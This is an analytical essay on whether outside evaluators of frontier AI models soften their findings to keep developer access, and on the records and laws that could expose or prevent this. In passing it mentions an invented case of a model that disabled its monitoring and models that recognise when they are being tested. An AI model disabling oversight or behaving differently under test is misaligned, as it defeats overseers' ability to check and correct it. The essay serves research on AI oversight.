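METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research comes closest to allowing this comparison. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. As in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, it published both finished versions and listed the issues it had dropped, two in this case. It also promised a further review if Anthropic's public report contained other changes that affected METR's opinion. But the list of disagreements and the 14 April draft remain private, so outsiders cannot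 tell whether METR dropped or weakened an objection before 27 April.

Other records give less detail about what was removed or changed. Sato listed only the kinds of material that METR had redacted from its GPT-5 evaluation. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR left out some supporting details without marking each omission, and called its decision about which omissions mattered "a subjective judgment call". Redwood Research and METR acknowledged changes of tone in their Hugging Face report but published no earlier version.

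Even a complete set of drafts would not show softening that happened before the evaluator began to write. It would also contain many legitimate changes, because developers correct real mistakes.

### Evaluators with and without access

Outsiders can also compare reports on the same model from an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill and one that does not. If the first evaluator consistently describes the results of the same tests more mildly, access dependence is a possible reason.

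However, evaluators' results often differ for ordinary reasons, so a gap between two of them may come from different prompts or software rather than softened findings. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Most results also lacked at least one setting that another tester would need to repeat them.

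Joint tests by governments provide fewer separate measurements of a model than their lists of participants suggest. Adan and colleagues found that in all three published exercises of the international network of institutes, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. The other members mostly contributed tasks, translations or analysis.

Agreement between two evaluators doesn't show that both reported everything they found. An evaluator with access to unreleased models and internal logs should find more faults than one with an ordinary account. If both publish equally mild reports, the one with better access may have held something back, but this is hard to confirm because nobody knows how many more faults it should have found.

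### One evaluator on different developers

Comparing reports by a single evaluator removes differences in style and strictness between evaluators. If METR wrote more gently about OpenAI, whose next model it hopes to test, than about DeepSeek, whose public weights it can download, access dependence might explain the difference.

However, the models may differ, and so may the work done on them. An evaluator can examine an American developer's internal monitoring but only run capability tests on a Chinese model, which leads to different kinds of report. Political instructions can also make reports differ, as in the American government centre's reports on Chinese and American models.

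### Retesting after release

Once a model is public, outsiders can repeat some of the evaluator's tests. If an evaluator reported that a model misbehaved in 2 of 100 runs and a retest found 6 of 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the figures were 20 and 60 of 1,000, chance would be a very poor explanation.

By the time someone retests a model, the developer may have changed it or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. To rule this out, a retester needs to know exactly what the evaluator tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, recommends recording the date of access, the model version, its settings and any visible safeguards.

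The public often never gets the version the evaluator tested. If the evaluator tested a model with its safeguards removed, the public version may behave much better even if no one exaggerated or softened the findings. Results for both versions would help explain the difference, but Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards.

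Retesting is best at exposing wrong or missing numbers. It cannot show that an evaluator placed an accurate number where few readers would see it or described it too favorably. Outsiders also cannot retest a company's internal monitoring.

### Evaluations that never produce a report

Because withheld findings leave no text to analyse, outsiders can instead check which announced evaluations have no report. How much a missing report reveals depends on how often the evaluator publishes serious results and how often it publishes harmless ones.

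Suppose 30% of evaluations find something serious. Evaluators publish half of the serious results and 90% of the harmless ones. Of 100 evaluations, 15 serious and 7 harmless ones then remain unpublished. The chance that an unpublished evaluation hides a serious finding is:

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07) ≈ 68%

The published record would also look too reassuring. It would contain 78 reports, 15 of them serious, so the share of serious findings would appear to be 19% instead of 30%.

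If evaluators published serious and harmless results equally often, a missing report would reveal nothing about the result. At a publication rate of 80% for both, 6 serious and 14 harmless evaluations would remain unpublished, and the chance of a hidden serious finding would be 30%, the same as for any evaluation. The table keeps the 30% rate of serious findings and changes the other two assumptions:

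| Serious results published | Harmless results published | Chance that a missing report hides a serious finding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 2% | 6% | 31% |

The third row describes an evaluator that publishes alarming results but not dull ones. Selective reporting is a familiar problem in science, and *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on publication bias, cites research linking it to a "file drawer" of negative or null results. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests that bias in AI safety research can run in either direction. Academics have reason to publish successful attacks on a model and leave out failed ones, while developers have reason to emphasise the defences they tested and omit attacks they did not run or results that are hard to disclose.

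In the last row, the evaluator publishes harmless results three times as often as serious ones, but it publishes so little that a missing report is normal. The American government centre may be in a similar position. NIST had counted more than 40 of its evaluations by May 2026, and very few led to a public report. The centre's silence about any one model is therefore weak evidence of a serious fault in that model. But if 30% of 40 evaluations found something serious, there were about 12 such evaluations, and the public has read about few of them.

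The 68% in the first row depends heavily on the true rate of serious findings, which is unknown. If only 10% of evaluations found something serious, it would fall to 36%. A withheld serious finding also would not prove that the evaluator feared losing access, because the developer may have blocked the report or officials may have classified it.

Counting withheld findings requires a list of evaluations that were started, which outsiders rarely have. METR publishes a dated list of its reviews and evaluations, but it shows finished work. The "silent exit option" in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* would have kept a withdrawal out of the count.

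### Hedging and tone

A researcher with many reports could count hedging words such as "may", "some" and "limited", or ask readers to rate how serious each summary sounds. An evaluator that hedges more when it writes about the companies it depends on may be softening its findings.

Some experimental evidence supports checking a report's wording for signs of softened findings. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) asked members of the public to communicate the probabilities of abstract events, and academic researchers to communicate findings from papers to policymakers. An incentive to persuade the audience made people 25–29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. The experts also slanted their words more than their numbers. For AI evaluations, this suggests looking for places where an evaluator had a figure, such as 12 of 100 runs, but wrote "occasionally".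 However, the experiments studied people who wanted to persuade, and an evaluator afraid of losing access might behave differently.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) counted hedges in reports produced by compliance checkers, which are tools that assess whether an AI system meets the requirements of the AI Act. On average, 65% of the sentences in these reports contained hedging, and for one checker it was 92%. Some of this hedging was appropriate, since compliance can depend on facts that the tool does not have. Counting hedges cannot separate appropriate ones from evasive ones, and the same limitation would apply to evaluators' reports.

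Evaluators also have honest reasons for careful wording, as METR (2025) explained in its notes on scientific communication. In a METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. METR considered titling its main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup" instead of "AI Slows Down Developers". The milder title had better statistical support, because the programmers had clearly expected too much from the tools, while the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. METR also thought the overestimate was more likely to hold in other settings.

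METR reported the slowdown because it was a real, measured effect, and because playing it down would have misled readers if METR's own beliefs about AI were wrong. It then added details about the programmers and their projects to the title and subtitle. Many readers of an earlier METR paper had assumed that a result about certain software tasks applied to all tasks, and METR wanted to prevent the same mistake.

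An analysis of tone would probably have classified the rejection of the title as softening and the added details as hedging. METR gives good reasons for both, but it is describing its own motives, and an evaluator that wanted to please a developer could offer the same reasons.

A better test would compare how often alarming and reassuring findings are hedged within one report. An evaluator that is merely careful should qualify both about equally often. If 60% of the alarming sentences contain a hedge and only 20% of the reassuring ones do, caution alone is a less convincing explanation, though the alarming evidence may have been weaker.

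### A comparison across evaluators and models

A researcher could separate softening from real differences by having two evaluators test the same two models. Evaluator A would depend on access from company X, and evaluator B on access from company Y. Both would run the same tests on the public versions, so better access could not explain a difference in their results. Readers who did not know the names of the evaluators or companies would then score each summary from 0 to 10 for how serious it sounded.

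Suppose that X's model deserves a score of 7 and Y's a score of 5, and that A always writes one point more harshly than B. Without softening, A's reports would score 8 and 6, and B's would score 7 and 5. Both evaluators would rate X's model two points worse. Now suppose each takes two points off its report on the company it depends on:

| Evaluator | Model from X | Model from Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
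| A, which depends on X | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B, which depends on Y | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Subtracting one score from the other within each row removes A's general harshness. Comparing the two rows then removes the real difference between the models, because both evaluators tested both models. This leaves a gap of four points. Each evaluator softened one report, so the average softening is half the gap, or two points.

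One group of readers could score how serious the findings seem from the evaluator's summary, while a second group scores the raw results without seeing the summary. If the raw results seemed serious and the summary did not, the evaluator had softened its wording. This would work even for a single report, but it would not detect a test that the evaluator chose not to run.

The design could still produce a false alarm. Company X may have invited A because A sincerely worries less about the kinds of fault that X's models have. The scores would then show the same pattern even if A held nothing back. Comparing A's reports from before and after A began to depend on X would help distinguish these explanations.

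There are currently too few evaluators for this comparison. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so no leading American developer could serve as its neutral comparison. Apollo Research and SecureBio study different risks, and their reports would rarely cover the same tests. A university team without special access could replace evaluator B. A Chinese model with public weights could replace developer Y's model, but attitudes towards China might affect the scores.

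There are also too few reports. METR's list of evaluations has 19 entries that involved the company and 3 that did not. Suppose readers' scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to access. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

2 × √(1/19 + 1/3) ≈ 1.24 points

The averages would have to differ by about 2.4 points before a standard statistical test could rule out chance. A researcher would need about 63 reports in each group to detect a one-point difference four times out of five.

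Reports from before and after Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team might offer another comparison. But METR lists only five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and they cover different models and subjects. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how many audits are done and how good they are. That could eventually produce enough data for such comparisons.

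### Records that would make detection possible

Most of these methods fail because the necessary records are private or do not exist. Four kinds of record would help:

| Record | What outsiders could find out | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of evaluations begun | Which evaluations never produced a report | Apparently no general register, only announcements of some individual evaluations |
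| Criteria for concern fixed in advance | Whether the evaluator raised its threshold after seeing the results | Isolated examples, such as the American centre's advance choice of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Log of changes between drafts | Which findings became milder, and why | METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports, which omit the earliest drafts |
| Sealed copy of the first full draft | Whether the published conclusions match the evaluator's original ones | No public example |

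A register entry could list the developer, the evaluator, the subject, the start date and the expected report date. The name of an unreleased model could stay secret until launch. Charnock and colleagues discuss a contract clause that would let a developer block the findings of an embedded assessment but still require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. They point out that the developer could then keep adverse findings from the public. Outsiders could at least count the blocked reports.

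Outsiders can use OpenAI's November 2026 announcements as a small register of expected reports. If Apollo Research's two reports have not appeared long after its four months at the company end, outsiders will know to ask why.

Criteria for concern work only if the evaluator writes them down before testing. METR's reviews of Anthropic define a "significant" issue as one that introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and a "critical" issue as one likely to affect the report's key conclusion. Readers can check METR's ratings against these definitions. But the definitions are less exact than a rule such as "more than 5% of runs", so an evaluator under pressure could still rate a "critical" issue as "significant". *EvalSafetyGap* recommends registering test protocols in advance and keeping null results.

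A log should record who asked for each change to an evaluation report, what the evaluator altered and what evidence justified it. If the text contains a secret, the entry could record only that the developer asked for a milder description of a safeguard and that the evaluator agreed. The log would be most useful for changes of emphasis, which redaction statements do not cover.

An evaluator could deposit a sealed copy of its first full draft with a third party, such as a university or a court, before the developer saw it. The third party would open the draft after a fixed period or if a dispute arose. In the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, this would make softening less attractive by raising the chance that it is exposed. Developers may object to their secrets leaving company premises, so the draft might have to stay there under a seal that the company could not break. Charnock and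 colleagues mention escrow, meaning storage with a third party, as one way to keep evaluators' notes secure, and warn that too much developer control over the notes could undermine an assessment's independence.

As an easier first step, evaluators could publish a hash of their draft or criteria on the day they finish it, without revealing the contents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single word of the file produces a different code. If the file later became public, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had altered the file. For a very short text, such as a threshold of 5%, the evaluator would have to add random characters before computing the hash so that nobody could discover the text by trying every likely number.

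If an evaluator publishes a hash of its first draft, readers who later see the draft can check that it has not changed. But the hash does not oblige anyone to release the draft, and an evaluator that expects readers to see it one day may soften it too.

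## Rules that protect critical reports

A register or a sealed draft makes it easier to detect when a report has been softened, but the developer can still delay the report, end the evaluator's access or choose a different evaluator next year. Most rules that would limit these powers are still proposals or voluntary promises, and the strictest American law requires no audits until 2028.

### The evaluators' letter of September 2026

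On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to host embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the minimum conditions for such work. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, according to Reuters. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit their employers. It sets out five conditions:

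- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns them, gives them other significant business or pays them according to their findings.
- Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
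- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods, discoveries or unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The signatories want such conditions to become standardised and enforceable, and cite the AEF-1 standard as an early example. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard, which SecureBio helped to write. But an evaluator's adoption of the standard does not oblige a developer to meet it, as SecureBio found when it had four days with OpenAI's Astra model. An evaluator can refuse terms that fall short of the standard, but then it learns nothing about the model.

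The first condition does not cover some financial ties. According to thezvi, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its November assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. A company that might receive such an offer has a reason to please OpenAI even if OpenAI neither owns it nor pays for particular findings.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies to charities they fund, and from those charities to evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an inspector of oil companies with the same connections. His test comes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, and it is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment less.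 He doesn't identify any finding that a donor influenced, but his argument shows that replacing developers' fees with donations can leave evaluators dependent on people who profit from the same companies.

### Limits on redaction and delay

Under the letter's third condition, companies could redact a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI has described a broader practice, in which assessors publish detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". An accuracy review can remove real mistakes, but it also lets the company's staff dispute conclusions they dislike. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research is stricter and forbids redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

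Of the five grounds for redaction, intellectual property gives developers the most discretion. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the overlap between intellectual property and evidence about risk leads to arguments and redactions. A developer that wants to remove an awkward passage can usually find some technical detail in it to claim as intellectual property. The narrow, predefined categories in METR's arrangement with Anthropic reduce this problem, as does METR's right to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified.

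The signatories also want the redaction process to be "time-limited", but the letter doesn't say how many days it should last. If an evaluator delivers its report ten days before a model's release and the developer takes the full 30 days its contract allows for review, the public won't see the report until 20 days after the release. The contract also needs to say what happens if the developer hasn't responded by the deadline. A slow developer loses its chance to comment if the evaluator may publish then, but it can delay the report indefinitely if the evaluator has to wait for an answer.

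Evaluators also need the right to disclose what a developer refused to show them. Apollo has this right when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more general version. Before testing, the evaluator would write down what evidence it needs and why. It would then record each later request for information and state in the report which questions it could not answer. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result. If a developer withheld its monitoring logs, the report would state that its monitoring could not be verified, and the developer could not present the lack of adverse findings as a success.

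This rule works only if the evaluator asks for access. An evaluator that expects a refusal may leave the logs out of its plan, and there is then no refusal to report. A second expert could catch the omission by reading the plan before testing begins. Kalkar and colleagues would give this review to the public body that approves evaluators.

### Retaliation against evaluators

In the fourth condition, the signatories name protections against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. They do not mention loss of future access, the penalty that matters most to an evaluator such as METR that takes no fees from developers. The general ban on retaliation would presumably cover it, but a developer could easily argue that it had simply chosen a different evaluator for its next model.

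A contract could forbid a developer from ending an evaluator's access because of an unfavourable finding. No developer appears to have published such a clause. Even with one, the evaluator would have to prove why it lost access, which is hard because it rarely has the developer's internal messages. The contract could make this easier by requiring the developer to give written reasons for any cut in access and letting a neutral arbitrator judge them.

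A ban on cancelling the current contract also does little for an evaluator that is worried about the next one. In the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, a guarantee of future access would have to last four years to make candour the better option. Future access was worth 40 units, candour raised the risk of losing it by 15 percentage points, and the expected loss from being caught softening a report was 3 units. If the developer guarantees next year's evaluation whatever the report says, 32 units remain at risk, and softening the report still avoids an expected loss of 0.15 × 32 = 4.8 units. A three-year guarantee reduces that figure to slightly above 3, and a four-year guarantee reduces it to about 2.5. The guarantee would also have to cover the quality of access, or the developer could keep inviting the evaluator but give it less time.

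Protection from lawsuits has got further in draft legislation. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress released in June 2026, would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This would let a small nonprofit publish a harsh finding without risking years of legal costs. It would also protect a careless evaluator whose mistakes damaged a developer, so it would need some other check on the quality of evaluators' work.

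### Protection for developers' employees

Evaluators also rely on employees willing to tell them what to look for. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies (reproduced in Quartz's *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*). At OpenAI, employees who refused to sign them lost their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories of the letter, had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

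The employees asked companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money staff had already earned. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators. These requests bind only companies that accept them.

Their main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In the earlier invented example, the engineer who knows that a model once disabled its monitoring may have no crime to report, so the law may not protect her if she tells an evaluator.

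New duties on developers could narrow the gap in protection. If a law made it an offence to hide relevant records from an auditor, an engineer who revealed a hidden log would be reporting a breach of the law. But a developer could still dismiss her and give another reason, and the disputed dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it is for outsiders to establish the real one. Reporting anonymously would not protect her much if few other people knew about the log.

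Whistleblower protection also suits serious accusations better than everyday conversation. An engineer who thinks a test missed something may not see herself as a whistleblower, and the protection would not put her on OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo.

### Testing without the developer's permission

Some researchers test public models through ordinary accounts, without asking the developer for special access. The developer can still stop them by closing the accounts or threatening to sue. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues published *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, which asked companies to protect this work. They named six companies whose terms prohibited such research on penalty of account suspension. An accompanying paper with 23 authors details the proposal further.

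More than 200 researchers signed the accompanying open letter, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They warned that the companies' rules were having a "chilling effect" and that AI companies were repeating the mistakes of social media platforms. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said researchers did find problems, but companies responded only to embarrassing public revelations.

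DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two demands. The first is a legal safe harbour for good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second is that independent reviewers handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies do not choose their own evaluators or suspend researchers who follow the rules.

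The demands for legal protection and for account access each address a risk that the other doesn't. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot thousands of disguised requests for dangerous instructions, and an automated system closes her account. A promise not to sue her doesn't restore the account, so the research still stops. If she gets the account back without that promise, she may be afraid to publish. Facebook interrupted the Ad Observatory's work without a lawsuit, by closing the researchers' accounts.

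Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warned that broad readings of company terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" could still deter people from looking for flaws. It recommended that providers promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken the company's rules for testing its models.

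A developer could get around this promise by writing narrow rules of engagement. If the rules allowed only 100 test requests a day, a researcher who sent 101 would lose the protection, and 100 might be too few to find a rare failure. Standard industry-wide rules would take this choice away from individual companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes such rules, along with a standard form for reporting flaws.

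A safe harbour also gives some protection to evaluators with special access, because outsiders who can freely test the public model are more likely to expose a softened report. But it doesn't help with the parts of an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat using an ordinary user account, such as checking how the model behaved before release or whether the company's monitors work.

### What the new laws require

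Governments have begun to write outside evaluation into law, but most of the new laws approve evaluators without requiring developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the American measures as of October 2026. Several concern independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The table adds the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The details of the code and of the Illinois revenue threshold come from MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

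| Measure | Status | Duty on developers | Who decides which evaluators qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time | No separate licensing body |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual audit from 2028 for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No body named; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" |
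| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | None | Same agency keeps a register of AI auditors, who must join by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None; a voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Assessment every six months for very large frontier developers | Commerce Department |

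Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. On 6 July, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028. These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny altogether, but they can choose lenient auditors because they commission the audits themselves. They presumably pay the auditors too, in which case "financially independent" cannot mean receiving no money from the developer.

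A public summary can be softer than the audit behind it. If an auditor lists nine minor problems and one serious one, a developer could accurately report that most of the problems were minor. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the developer and the body that approves evaluators, and also to a regulator or court if the developer has to correct something. The public would get a statement with compulsory sections on what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. If the evaluator wrote these sections, the developer could not choose the emphasis.

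Under California's SB 813, an organisation can earn an official designation as an evaluator by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire designated evaluators. The designation could help a strict evaluator find work if insurers or customers insist on it, but it does not by itself give the evaluator access to a company that refuses.

In Connecticut, developers that pass an evaluation can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This reward may attract developers that would otherwise avoid evaluation, but it also gives them a new reason to look for an evaluator who will pass them.

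The FRONTIER AI Act would require independent assessments nationwide. In a 2026 Fortune article, Andrew Freedman of Fathom and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield supported it because, they argued, the public had learned of recent AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. They expected independent verification to become a profession, and insurers to use its results to price risks they cannot assess today. Evaluators with insurers as clients would depend less on developers' goodwill. Congress received the bill in July and has not passed it, so no federal law requires these assessments yet.

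Anthropic has sent Congress a draft of its own. Under this draft, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a weapon or loss of control that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high threshold prevents officials from halting a product over a minor fault, but it also gives a single judgement large consequences for the developer. An evaluator that found a danger near the threshold would know that calling it "imminent" could stop a launch, and would then be under the most pressure to soften its report.

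The voluntary White House accord of 29 September covers more of the big American companies than any duty in state law, but its terms are much vaguer. NPR reported that its signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page text does not explain how evaluators should conduct their reviews, so the pledge is easy to keep. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and thezvi thought this plausible even though the same agreements fell short of Altman's earlier pledge.

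### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Developers that now cooperate voluntarily might do only the minimum once the law specifies it. A company can hand over a model and thousands of pages while leaving out the one record that matters, a problem reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research (2026) argues that shallow access could defeat the purpose of the EU code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act if evaluators cannot look inside models that recognise when they are being tested. X's conduct under European law supports this concern, since it rejected nearly all the researchers who asked it for data, despite its legal duty.

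The best reply is to make the duty to provide access more specific. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator define the access it needs, let the developer propose an alternative, and give an arbitrator the final decision. Whether this produces better access than voluntary arrangements depends on the developer. It would probably help most with companies that invite no evaluators. Anthropic already gives METR more access than a cautious arbitrator might order, and it could use a legal minimum as an excuse to offer less.

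Giving outside evaluators access to closed frontier models also creates security risks. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, examined these risks and the precautions against them in a paper that Google supported. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* lists what could leak if companies share models before release: product plans, information about capabilities and demonstrations of the model misbehaving. Such demonstrations could be valuable to the public but would embarrass the developer, which can describe an unwelcome finding as a security problem.

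Vetting staff, using secure rooms and penalising leaks can reduce the real risks without giving the developer control over the conclusions. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly. It also examines cryptography and specialised hardware that might let evaluators run a test without either side revealing its secrets. These tools would not help an evaluator interview staff or inspect how a company responds to alarms.

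A mandatory audit still leaves a developer with leverage if it picks the auditor, and may even increase that leverage by adding a fee. If a fee raises the value of each evaluation from the earlier model's 10 units to 15, future work is worth 60 units instead of 40, and softening a report saves the auditor 0.15 × 60 = 9 units. The chance of exposure would then have to exceed 30% for a candid report to leave the auditor better off. If the auditor were drawn at random from a qualified list, a harsh report would not affect its chance of future work, so softening would save nothing. Kalkar and colleagues propose routing the money through a common fund to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. None of the American laws in their survey seems to take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

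Random selection would require a large enough pool of qualified auditors. At present, SecureBio might be the only serious candidate for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

Industry or government could also influence whoever approves evaluators. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department would license them. The June discussion draft would give most of the licensing work to the department's own testing centre, despite its duties towards American industry. An evaluator that feared losing its licence after a severe report on an American model would face the same temptation as one that feared losing a developer's invitation. A proposed Ohio law would let the state withdraw a licence if an evaluator's independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. Both reasons are sensible, but officials could use them as pretexts.

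Published reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder to punish a candid evaluator this way. Having several licensing bodies would also help, because an evaluator that lost favour in Washington might still qualify in California. The June draft would weaken this protection by overriding some state laws on AI.

### The step each rule leaves open

| Rule | What it can prevent | What a developer or evaluator can still do |
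|---|---|---|
| Named grounds for redaction | Deletion of a finding because it is embarrassing | Classify the evidence as intellectual property |
| Review deadline | Indefinite delay | Schedule the review to end after the launch |
| Right to disclose a refusal | A report that hides gaps in access | Avoid asking for what the developer might refuse |
| Ban on retaliation | Open expulsion of a critic | Offer a shorter test next time, or no next time |
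| Whistleblower protection | Punishment of staff who report illegal acts | Restrict everyday contact between staff and evaluators |
| Safe harbour | Lawsuits and bans over tests of public models | Keep unreleased models and internal systems out of reach |
| Mandatory audit | Refusal of all outside scrutiny | Choose a lenient auditor |
| Licensing of evaluators | Unqualified or openly dependent auditors | Influence the licensing body |

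The rules would work better in combination. Mandatory audits with randomly chosen auditors, together with a limited list of grounds for redaction, would protect both the critics whom developers would otherwise not invite back and what those critics write. No jurisdiction has combined these rules. The closest existing arrangement, METR's with Anthropic, gives METR strong publication rights but depends on Anthropic's own promise. Illinois law requires an audit but lets the company choose the auditor.
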